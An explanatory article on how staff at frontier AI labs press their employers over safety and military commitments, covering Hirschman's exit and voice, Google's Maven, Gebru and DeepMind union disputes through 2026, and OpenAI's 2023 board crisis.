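# Internal dissent and safety commitments within frontier AI labs

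## How staff can press an AI lab, and who decides

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have made public promises about safety, and people who worked at them have petitioned, resigned, gone to court or lost their jobs in disputes over such promises. Internal dissent is staff opposition, public or private, to an employer's decision, and it includes resigning in protest.

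A safety commitment is a stated promise that limits what a lab will build, release or sell, or that reserves resources for safety. Examples include a pledge to keep a company's AI out of weapons and a promise to set aside computing power for safety research. The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, published policies that set out the safeguards required at dangerous capability levels, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the lab must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Because the lab writes the framework and can amend it, a dispute may be about whether the lab broke a commitment or whether it should have changed one.

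### The chain of decision

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model gives useful help with a cyberattack. The researcher tells a manager and the safety team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities and works on safeguards. The safety team writes up its results for an internal advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews capability tests and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The chief executive, or a senior manager with delegated authority, then decides whether to release the model, delay it or add protections.

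The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety and security decisions. Ordinarily, shareholders choose a company's directors. Anthropic has added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint members of its board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its leaders answer to a parent company with many other businesses.

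Boards, board committees, trusts and internal advisory groups are all governance bodies if they have a formal say over safety decisions, but their powers differ considerably. An advisory group can recommend a delay, which management can ignore, while a board can order one. However, board members work part-time and learn most of what they know about a model from the managers whose judgement they are supposed to check. Investors may have no formal say but still influence decisions, because a lab that will need more money next year has to consider what they will accept.

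Most staff can raise a problem but have no part in the later steps of this chain. Weak internal membership means belonging to an organisation without having a vote, union or other formal share in its decisions. Many lab employees own shares in their company, which gives them a strong interest in the share price but, with holdings of ordinary size, almost no power over company policy.

### What staff can do, and what it costs them

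Staff who disagree with a decision still have several ways to press the lab, and each has a price.

| Means | How it can work | What the person risks or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Puts the reasons before people who can change course without losing face | Standing with managers; with no public record, they can let the matter drop |
| Report to the board | Reaches the people who can overrule the chief executive | The trust of every manager bypassed on the way |
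| Open letter | Shows how many colleagues agree, and draws the press | Exposure to the employer; anonymous signatures are safer and carry less weight |
| Leak | Puts documents in front of reporters or officials | Dismissal and possibly a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality |
| Resignation | Takes away labour that the lab needs, and shows that the objection is serious | Salary, shares not yet earned and all inside access |
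| Lawsuit | Can force out documents and end in a binding order | Legal fees, years of waiting, and the need to show a breach of law and not just of a promise |
| Union | Gives staff a standing body to bargain for them | Long organising work, with the risk of retaliation before recognition |

The personal risks of dissent vary. A researcher with savings and three job offers can resign on principle without losing much, while a colleague whose visa depends on the job may hesitate to sign a letter. Departing employees may also face a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them from criticizing the company after they leave. The law protects only some disclosures, depending on the country and the kind of wrongdoing.

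### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how people respond when a firm, party or other organisation they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee quits. Voice means trying to change what one objects to without leaving, through complaint, petition or protest.

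Staff who resign don't have to argue their case, but managers may not learn why they left and may assume they got a better offer elsewhere. Staff who stay and object can explain the problem, but this takes time and nerve, and managers can ignore them unless they have some leverage, which is often the possibility that they will resign. Exit and voice, as Hirschman called these two options, can therefore support each other. He saw that they can also interfere with each other, because people who can leave easily have less reason to stay and argue, and those who care most about quality tend to leave first. His example was parents who move their children from a declining public school to a private one, which deprives the public school of the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. A safety team is in much the same position when its most worried members resign.

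Loyalty, the third term, is the attachment that makes a member stay when leaving would be easier. It gives voice more time to work and makes a threat to leave more alarming when it comes from a loyal member, but it can also keep people quiet.

Hirschman also described organisations whose products affect everybody, members or not, and AI labs fit this case well. A customer can escape a bad brand of toothpaste by no longer buying it, but a researcher who believes that a lab is about to release a dangerous model will still live in the same world as that model after resigning. This gives the researcher a reason to stay, which can seem sufficient for a very long time, since things would presumably be worse if they left. Hirschman used this reasoning to explain why so few American officials who disliked the Vietnam War resigned over it.

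Barry (1974), an early critic of the book, set out to take apart its internal logic in *Review Article*. One difficulty with the scheme that matters a great deal for labs is that leaving and speaking are separate choices. People can stay and complain, stay and say nothing, leave quietly, or leave and publish their reasons. A public resignation is both exit and voice, and probably the strongest signal a single employee can send. A non-disparagement clause is meant to separate the two, so that the company loses the employee but avoids public criticism.

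### When the money comes from outside

*The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973), by the American sociologists McCarthy and Zald, describes organisations that hardly need members, unlike Hirschman's, which suffer when members leave. McCarthy and Zald could find no dramatic rise in the time and energy that ordinary Americans gave to causes in the 1960s, although the decade looked like one of mass participation. In national surveys from 1955 and 1962, more than half of the respondents belonged to no voluntary association, and voter turnout in the 1960s stayed within a few points of the 1950s. Funding from foundations, churches and affluent donors had grown, however, and with it the number of paid jobs in organisations that worked for a cause.

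In what McCarthy and Zald called the classical model of a social movement, people with a common grievance band together and supply the money, the labour and most of the leaders. The leaders have to listen to these members because the movement depends on them. Once a foundation pays the bills, however, leaders can hire skilled and experienced staff instead of relying on volunteers, and the staff can reach journalists and legislators directly, without mobilising a crowd. The organisation then depends on its funders instead of its members, who lose their hold on the leadership. McCarthy and Zald gave the example of how civil rights organisations responded to charges of antisemitism. The NAACP and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which depended on Jewish donors, acted to protect those ties, while the more militant Congress of Racial Equality was more willing to appeal to its mass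 base.

They gave the resulting type a name, the professional social movement, and a list of traits:

- leaders who work for the cause full time;
- a large share of resources from outside the group whose grievance is at issue;
- a very small membership, or none, or one that exists on paper;
- an effort to appear to speak for a potential constituency;
- attempts to influence policy toward that constituency.

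Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, was a recent example at the time. It had about 30 professional staff, seed money from donors such as John D. Rockefeller 3rd and the Ford Motor Company, and a claimed 108,000 members who paid $15 in dues. Their only serious influence over policy was the ability to stop paying. The hungry had no part at all in an inquiry into hunger in America, which was paid for by a union, six foundations and an anti-poverty group. McCarthy and Zald argued that the inquiry could function without the people it spoke for, though they did not accuse it of misrepresenting anyone. They also expected such organisations to expand their definition of a problem to fit the funds and staff available.

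Four years later, McCarthy and Zald (1977) generalised their argument in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*. They emphasised "conscience constituents", supporters who back a cause without standing to gain from it. They were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to support a movement, so that money and organisation explain its rise and fall better than the depth of the grievance. They called this a partial theory, based mostly on left-wing American organisations. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, argued that discontent matters alongside resources and political opportunity, and that a group's ability to mobilise depends mainly on how well organised it already is. That correction is useful for labs, where people who share an office and a chat system can assemble a petition overnight without a union.

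McCarthy and Zald wrote about social movements, not companies, but some of their argument also applies to AI labs. A lab that says it builds AI for the benefit of humanity speaks for people who cannot vote, pay dues or leave, while its money comes from investors, partners and customers. It also gives safety work to paid specialists, so other researchers may come to see safety as someone else's job. If labs behave as movements did, their decisions should shift toward what funders will accept as funding grows, and they should come to define the safety problem as whatever the specialist team has the budget to measure. Both predictions are conjectures, and the cases could contradict them.

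Other parts of the comparison do not apply to labs. Shareholders own a company by right, and most lab employees never had control to lose, though OpenAI is a less clear case because it began as a non-profit. In a movement organisation, paid specialists displace the members and end up close to power, whereas in a lab they are often the dissenters. Unlike the members of Common Cause, lab staff also hold equity, so when a lab arranges for outsiders to buy employees' shares, staff profit from the same rising price as investors.

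Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed a related theory with firms in mind. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), they argued that an organisation gives way to whoever controls a resource it needs and cannot easily replace. Money is one such resource, and skill may be another in an AI lab.

### Experts with bargaining power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), written at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is the fullest attempt to work out how much leverage that skill provides. Belfield surveyed activism from 2013 to 2019 by AI researchers, engineers, academics, students and campaigners, and concluded that some of it had worked because they shared a culture and were in short supply. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had made the point about short supply in 2019, when he advised researchers who disliked a company's conduct to "vote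 with their feet".

Belfield analysed the shared culture as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who agree about how their subject works, what counts as evidence and what policy they want. Nuclear scientists and strategists formed such a community before the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. The political scientist Mai'a Cross had listed the conditions under which such groups persuade governments, and Belfield applied them to AI. The issue should be uncertain and prominent, and AI was both. The experts need access to decision-makers, which AI experts had. It helps if the question is technical and there is respected data on it. Such data existed on bias and error rates in machine learning, but not on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons that nobody had yet deployed. Experts also do better early, before the terms of debate are set, and better still if they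 are more united than their opponents. Belfield was less confident that these last two conditions would hold in the future, because he expected the debate to become more political and thought the camp that favoured working with the military might be more cohesive.

In his second framework, Belfield treated the same people as employees. Bargaining power here is the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. He took five factors from the labour-law literature and judged that four favoured AI staff.

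- **The product.** Technology companies sell services that need constant upkeep, so management cannot sit out a long dispute. Those that sell to the public also have to mind their reputation. Google is more exposed in this way than Palantir, which lives on large clients.
- **The structure of bargaining.** This was the factor on the employers' side. Few technology workers had a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking even after they left.
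- **The technology of production.** Research needs highly skilled people, and a skeleton crew cannot keep it going. A shift from research to routine implementation would weaken the staff's position.
- **Supply and demand.** Salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little experience pointed to a shortage. Estimates of the world's AI talent ran from 22,400 to 300,000, however, and universities were training more.
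- **Commitment to collective action.** In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products that they thought might harm society, against 5 per cent of technology workers in general.

A boycott in April 2018 tested whether scarce expertise gives people leverage over an institution. Fifty signatories pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not develop such weapons. The boycotters were outsiders with little to lose, so the case is a weak guide to what employees can do. The main example from inside a company is the letter by some 3,000 Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then declined to renew.

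In an appendix, Belfield described the dispute over military AI as a game among veto players, actors who must all agree before the status quo can change. Government and management seem to have thought they were the only two players, but staff turned out to be a third. Staff can preserve the status quo by refusing to start a weapons project. They can't use the same veto to make a lab slow its next model or spend more on safety, because those are changes to what the lab is already doing, and management can veto them.

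Belfield chose his cases to illustrate his argument, and they lean toward success, though he noted that protests over contracts with American immigration agencies had no such clear result. He left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand, and whether a larger workforce, no longer drawn from the same few academic conferences, would hold together. On the second question, Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, built on Belfield's work and still saw AI researchers and engineers as able to change what their companies do, but added that their resistance seemed to have lessened in recent years, even as large AI companies took on more military work. The evidence for the decline is thin, and much of it comes from outside peer-reviewed research. Reis also suggested that scholars of collective action had paid these workers little attention because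 the workers seemed too skilled, mobile and free in their work to have much incentive to resist. Belfield had counted the same mobility as a source of power. Both views are compatible with Hirschman's account, since an easy exit makes a threat to leave credible but also makes it tempting to leave without arguing. The 2026 dispute over political donations by OpenAI's president offers later evidence on the scarcity of talent.

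### Four questions to put to each dispute

Disputes at different labs become easier to compare if one asks the same things of each.

1. **Money.** What did outside funding do to the dissent? Investors and partners can raise the cost of keeping a promise. A share sale can tie staff to the company's price, or make them rich enough to leave.
2. **Specialist teams.** What came of putting safety in the hands of dedicated experts? A team of that kind has knowledge and a place in the chain of decision, and management can also starve it of resources or dissolve it.
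3. **Membership.** What could staff achieve without a formal vote or a union, and did their scarcity make up for the lack?
4. **Governance bodies.** How did the board, committee, trust or advisory group respond? It matters whether its members heard the objection at all, and whether they had the power to act on it and used it.

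## Google and DeepMind staff: petitions, dismissals and a union, 2018 to 2026

Google's staff have fought over military work since 2018, longer than the staff of any other frontier lab, and they won the first round.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Reporters revealed Google's involvement in March 2018, and by April about 3,000 employees had signed an open letter against it. More than 4,000 later signed, and Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen people had resigned. In June, as Belfield recounts, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and released its AI Principles.

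In a section of the Principles headed "Applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to build or supply AI for weapons made chiefly to injure people, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. It left itself free to do other work for armed forces, such as cybersecurity and training. In October Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might not fit the Principles and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications, so it is hard to tell how much the staff influenced the decision.

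Staff got Google to leave Maven but did not stop the programme. Google kept working on it until the contract ran out, and the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the military has since used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

In August 2018 news broke of Google's Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two employees who circulated a letter against it complained that having to keep protesting was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, and the walkout helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. A year later Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had repeatedly breached its data-security rules. The employees said the firings were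 retaliation.

### Timnit Gebru and the Ethical AI team

Google also employed specialists to study the harms of its technology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped show that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and several other co-authors. The paper dealt with the problems of ever larger language models: their energy use, biases in training text that nobody can inspect in full, and fluent output that readers mistake for understanding. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it.

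By her account, she asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, they could agree on a departure date later. She had also sent an internal mailing list a blunt message about how the company treated women and minorities. In early December Google cut off her access, and she announced that it had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had offered to resign unless Google met her demands, and that Google had accepted. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive material,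 never for the quality of the literature review.

Both sides agree that managers ordered the retraction and that Gebru set conditions, but they disagree about whether she had resigned and whether the review was ordinary quality control. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the distrust the affair had caused and promised to look into what had happened, but Gebru did not come back. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

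The paper was still published in March 2021 and became famous, partly because of the dispute. The case also shows a limit of specialist staffing. The team had brought Google expertise and a good reputation among researchers, but its members needed permission to publish from managers who were building the models they studied. Their expertise gave them no say in that decision, and the support of nearly 2,700 colleagues afterwards did not change this.

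### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold the London lab to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military or intelligence use of its technology, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure under a semi-independent board, because they thought no single company should control a very powerful AI system. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed.

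DeepMind had little bargaining power because it depended on its parent company's money. In 2019 alone, Google's parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed. The former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), quotes what Hassabis told his biographer about the experience. Hassabis had first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, which would hold whoever was in charge. He later focused on building trust with Google's leaders and keeping a seat "at the table". In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind. The lab's work now went into Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which Google's cloud business sells to outside customers. The promise of 2014 therefore came to depend on which customers that business accepted.

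### The 2024 letter and the end of the pledge

In 2021 the Israeli government signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract, called Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon. In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins against the contract at Google's offices in New York and California, and Google fired about 50 people. The next month some 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the lab, signed a letter to their leaders, Time magazine reported in August. They asked the leaders to investigate military customers, end those customers' access and create a new governance body to prevent military use in future. Managers pointed to Google's AI Principles and its terms for cloud customers. Staff told Time that they had received no meaningful response.

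On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-signed a blog post announcing new AI Principles that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. Those bans had been the main gain of the Maven protest and had lasted less than seven years. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. The new principles replaced the bans with a judgement about whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". That is hard to accept, because anyone could have checked a new contract against the old list, but nobody outside the company can check how it weighs benefits and risks.

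### The Pentagon deal and the letters of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract terms against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which can deter any customer with military business. Staff at rival companies supported Anthropic. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. In March a smaller group, including Jeff Dean, by then Google's Chief Scientist, signed an amicus brief (a statement to a court by outsiders to the case) supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. A separate petition to slow AI development followed in July.

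The protests affected Google's standing with some Pentagon officials. The New York Times reported on 18 March that these officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 and because the brief reminded them that the company might back out again.

Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to give management a contract it could sign. His fuller account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), is the primary source for what happened. His effort began in January with Google's cloud sales to immigration agencies, after federal agents killed two people. He thought Pichai would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might care about ten who were hard to replace, or about Dean alone. Turner thought a few stars held nearly all the bargaining power that Belfield had attributed to AI staff in general because of their scarcity. He also thought it was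 risky to rely on several stars, because Google could offer some of them large retention bonuses and the rest would lose confidence in one another.

He collected about 250 signatures from Google's AI researchers on a petition to Dean, and wrote a 25-page proposal, partly on vacation days. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on drafts. Its main provisions were these:

- Contracts would forbid autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence.
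- The Chief Scientist would appoint a review body of seven, with two seats for the cloud business, to advise on contracts. It could delay a deal by ten days at most.
- Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would say that it had.
- Anyone who wanted to dissolve the body would have to give notice and disclose which breaches it had found and not yet resolved.

The last two provisions were a response to what had happened to the weapons pledge. Turner assumed that management would sometimes override its own rules and tried to ensure that staff would see when it did.

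At a lunch on 17 March Turner suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply. After a reminder, one of them referred him to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he would not hear back for months. Turner then asked the senior pair to decide whether Hassabis should see the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they did not reply.

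On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed an AI deal with the Pentagon, just after more than 600 employees had asked Pichai in a letter to refuse classified work. Google made no internal announcement, and Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* relays a report that the terms exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, but give Google no right to control or veto what the government does. Turner reads the restrictions as non-binding.

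Turner's proposal was never rejected, but nobody with authority is known to have assessed it. Only Turner has given an account of these events, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is a guess based on the outcome. He also concedes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so some internal check still worked. Turner left on 9 June and knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Dean left Google later in the summer, with no public sign that the deal was the reason.

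### Why the first petition won and later ones lost

An obvious explanation is that fewer people signed. The shares below are rough and, except in the 2024 row, are based on the headcount of Google's parent, Alphabet, at the time.

| Protest | Signatures | Share of staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 4 to 5% | Google let the contract lapse |
| Letter for Gebru, 2020 | Nearly 2,700 | 2% | An apology, no reinstatement |
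| DeepMind letter, 2024 | About 200 | 5% of the lab | Contracts continued |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | Over 600 | 0.3% | Google signed the deal |

The number of signatories probably affected whether a petition succeeded. But the 2024 DeepMind letter achieved nothing, although about the same share of the lab signed it as had signed the Maven letter across the whole company. Its signatories were also at a disadvantage because they worked outside the cloud business, which held the contracts.

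The size of the contracts only partly explains Google's decisions about them. Google's cloud chief told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth $9 million, though leaked emails showed that salespeople hoped for $250 million a year. Nimbus is far larger, but the Pentagon agreement that Google won in 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, a small sum for a company with yearly revenue of about $400 billion. By 2026, refusing government work had become riskier. Turner warned colleagues in a memo that Google had many other government contracts and faced antitrust cases brought by the same government, and the treatment of Anthropic showed that a company could be harmed for refusing.

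Fear of losing their jobs may explain why few employees signed petitions, but it can't explain why management felt free to ignore those who did. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and dismissed the Nimbus protesters a year later, and both must have made people hesitate to sign. But DeepMind staff lost too, even though *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years.

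Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies with comparable Pentagon deals. Google faced similar apparent pressure from competitors in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft were also openly selling to the Pentagon, but it pulled back anyway. The difference in 2026 was that the one lab to refuse had been punished for it.

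The explanation that best fits the military cases is that staff can refuse to build something only when Google needs them to build it. Maven required Google's engineers to adapt software for drone footage. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government work, and that Google had postponed it. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted Gemini, which already existed, so Google did not have to ask any team to build a weapon, and staff had no such request to refuse. Turner supposes that Gemini runs on servers inside the military's own network, where Google's staff would not see how anyone used it.

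The status quo had also changed. In Belfield's analysis, staff can stop a company from starting something new but cannot force it to change course. In 2018, military AI was the new activity. By 2026, Google had dropped the pledge and had reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes" for its unclassified Pentagon work, so staff were asking the company to change course.

### The London union

The union drive at DeepMind's London office is an attempt to regain leverage for staff. Organisers have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work likely to improve Gemini substantially but continue their other work. This would put pressure on Google through the product that every customer buys, whichever contract the staff object to.

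In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representing at least 1,000 London staff. Of the CWU's members at DeepMind, 98 per cent had voted in favour, but Fortune (2026) noted that the staff as a whole had held no vote. Press reports that DeepMind had voted to unionise were therefore exaggerated. The unions have not published a membership figure, though the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 staff were seeking to join.

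The organisers have four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent ethics body;
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily for collective bargaining on pay, hours and holiday, but offered talks through a public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer started a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can require an employer to recognise a union.

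That route became easier just before the request. Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that until April 2026 a union had to show that a majority of the workforce was likely to support it. In a ballot, it also needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the bargaining unit. A simple majority of votes cast is now enough, according to the government's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). With 1,200 staff, a union would have needed at least 480 votes under the old rule, but if only 400 of them vote, it now needs 201.

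As of 1 December 2026 Google still recognised no union at DeepMind. Steinhorn reported that a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was coming soon, and the union supporters she spoke to hoped for a turnout above half. Google signed an agreement with another union, Prospect, in November, but it leaves out DeepMind, as UA.News notes in *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. The agreement lets Prospect meet and recruit Google's other British staff, as Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, but grants no right to bargain.

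Winning the ballot would not force DeepMind to negotiate over military contracts. When British law forces an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to cover more. DeepMind's management already takes this position, according to Steinhorn. The law also protects strikers only when their dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. The demand for a right to refuse projects has the best chance under these rules, because it can be written as a term in each person's contract. A strike to make Google drop the Pentagon as a customer would be much less likely to be protected.

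American law makes a similar distinction. An employer must bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and other terms of employment. A union may raise the choice of customers or products, but the employer may decline to discuss it. The law also protects employees without a union who act together over their working conditions, but it may not protect a protest about how a customer uses the product. DeepMind's American staff can join the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises workers across the company but has no general right to bargain for them.

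Staff made their clearest gain of 2026 after a researcher resigned. Sofia Liguori, who had worked on electricity grids at DeepMind and helped to organise the union, quit in October over military work and published her employment contract, which contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Clubic reports that after an outcry among staff, Google said internally that it would not enforce the clause against former employees, and that new contracts reportedly no longer include the restriction on speaking after departure. Current employees want it removed from their contracts too.

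## OpenAI's staff and the board that removed its chief executive, 2023

Google's staff mostly failed to change their management's mind, but OpenAI's staff prevailed over their board of directors in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless the company brought him back, and it did so in five days. The board had a duty to put OpenAI's mission before profit.

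### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power this required, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit to take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

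The nonprofit's board controlled the company. It could even declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. Salib (2024) explains in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that Microsoft and other partners would then lose any further right to the technology. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

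Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's funding but had no seat on its board. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* lists investments of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft also provided the computers OpenAI used to train its models and had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

OpenAI gave its staff a large part of their pay in "profit participation units", a form of equity that entitled them to a share of the company's future profits. Staff could turn the units into cash only when OpenAI arranged for outside investors to buy them.

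### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman. In a public statement the same day (OpenAI, 2023), they gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it hard for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay at the company, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman quit within hours. So did three others, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to a report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

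Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back, but the talks failed on Sunday. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts how the board that day replaced Murati, who had championed Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

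A letter to the board began circulating early on Monday. Its signatories said the directors had shown themselves unfit to oversee OpenAI, and threatened to join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, by the end of the day. The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

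On Sunday night Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return as chief executive, as Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports. On Monday he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and signed the employees' letter, which demanded his own resignation from the board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the only directors still resisting the letter's demands.

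They settled late on Tuesday 21 November, on terms that reversed Altman's removal but gave the old board some concessions. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also came back, but neither regained a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman also accepted an outside investigation of the events.

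### What the share sale put at stake

A month before the dismissal, OpenAI was negotiating a tender offer, in which investors would buy existing units from staff and other holders. The price implied a company valuation of $86 billion, about three times the $28 billion of an April funding round, according to HRKatha. The venture firm Thrive Capital led the buyers, who planned to spend at least $1 billion.

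The dismissal put the share sale in doubt. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected a sale, or expected a lower price. The sale was back on track after Altman returned, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark). Holders got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell.

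Suppose an engineer holds units worth $3 million at the $86 billion valuation and plans to sell a third of them. Assume that the units' value is proportional to the company's, and ignore tax.

| What happens | Cash now | Value of remaining units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead at $86 billion | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| It goes ahead at $50 billion | $0.58 million | $1.16 million | $1.74 million |
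| It fails and the value returns to $28 billion | None | $0.98 million | $0.98 million |
| OpenAI collapses | None | None | None |

The gap between the first outcome and the third is about $2.02 million. If the engineer believes that Altman's return would raise the chance of a full-price sale from 10 to 90 per cent, and that OpenAI's value would fall to $28 billion without one, his return is worth about $1.6 million to her (0.8 × $2.02 million).

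The $3 million holding is an assumption, but a plausible one. If the 770 staff had shared $1 billion of purchases equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. In practice, former employees and investors could sell too, and roughly half the workforce had joined since January 2023, when Altman gave the headcount as 375. These newer staff had earned few units, and many had little or nothing to sell that winter, though units granted in the spring had tripled in value on paper.

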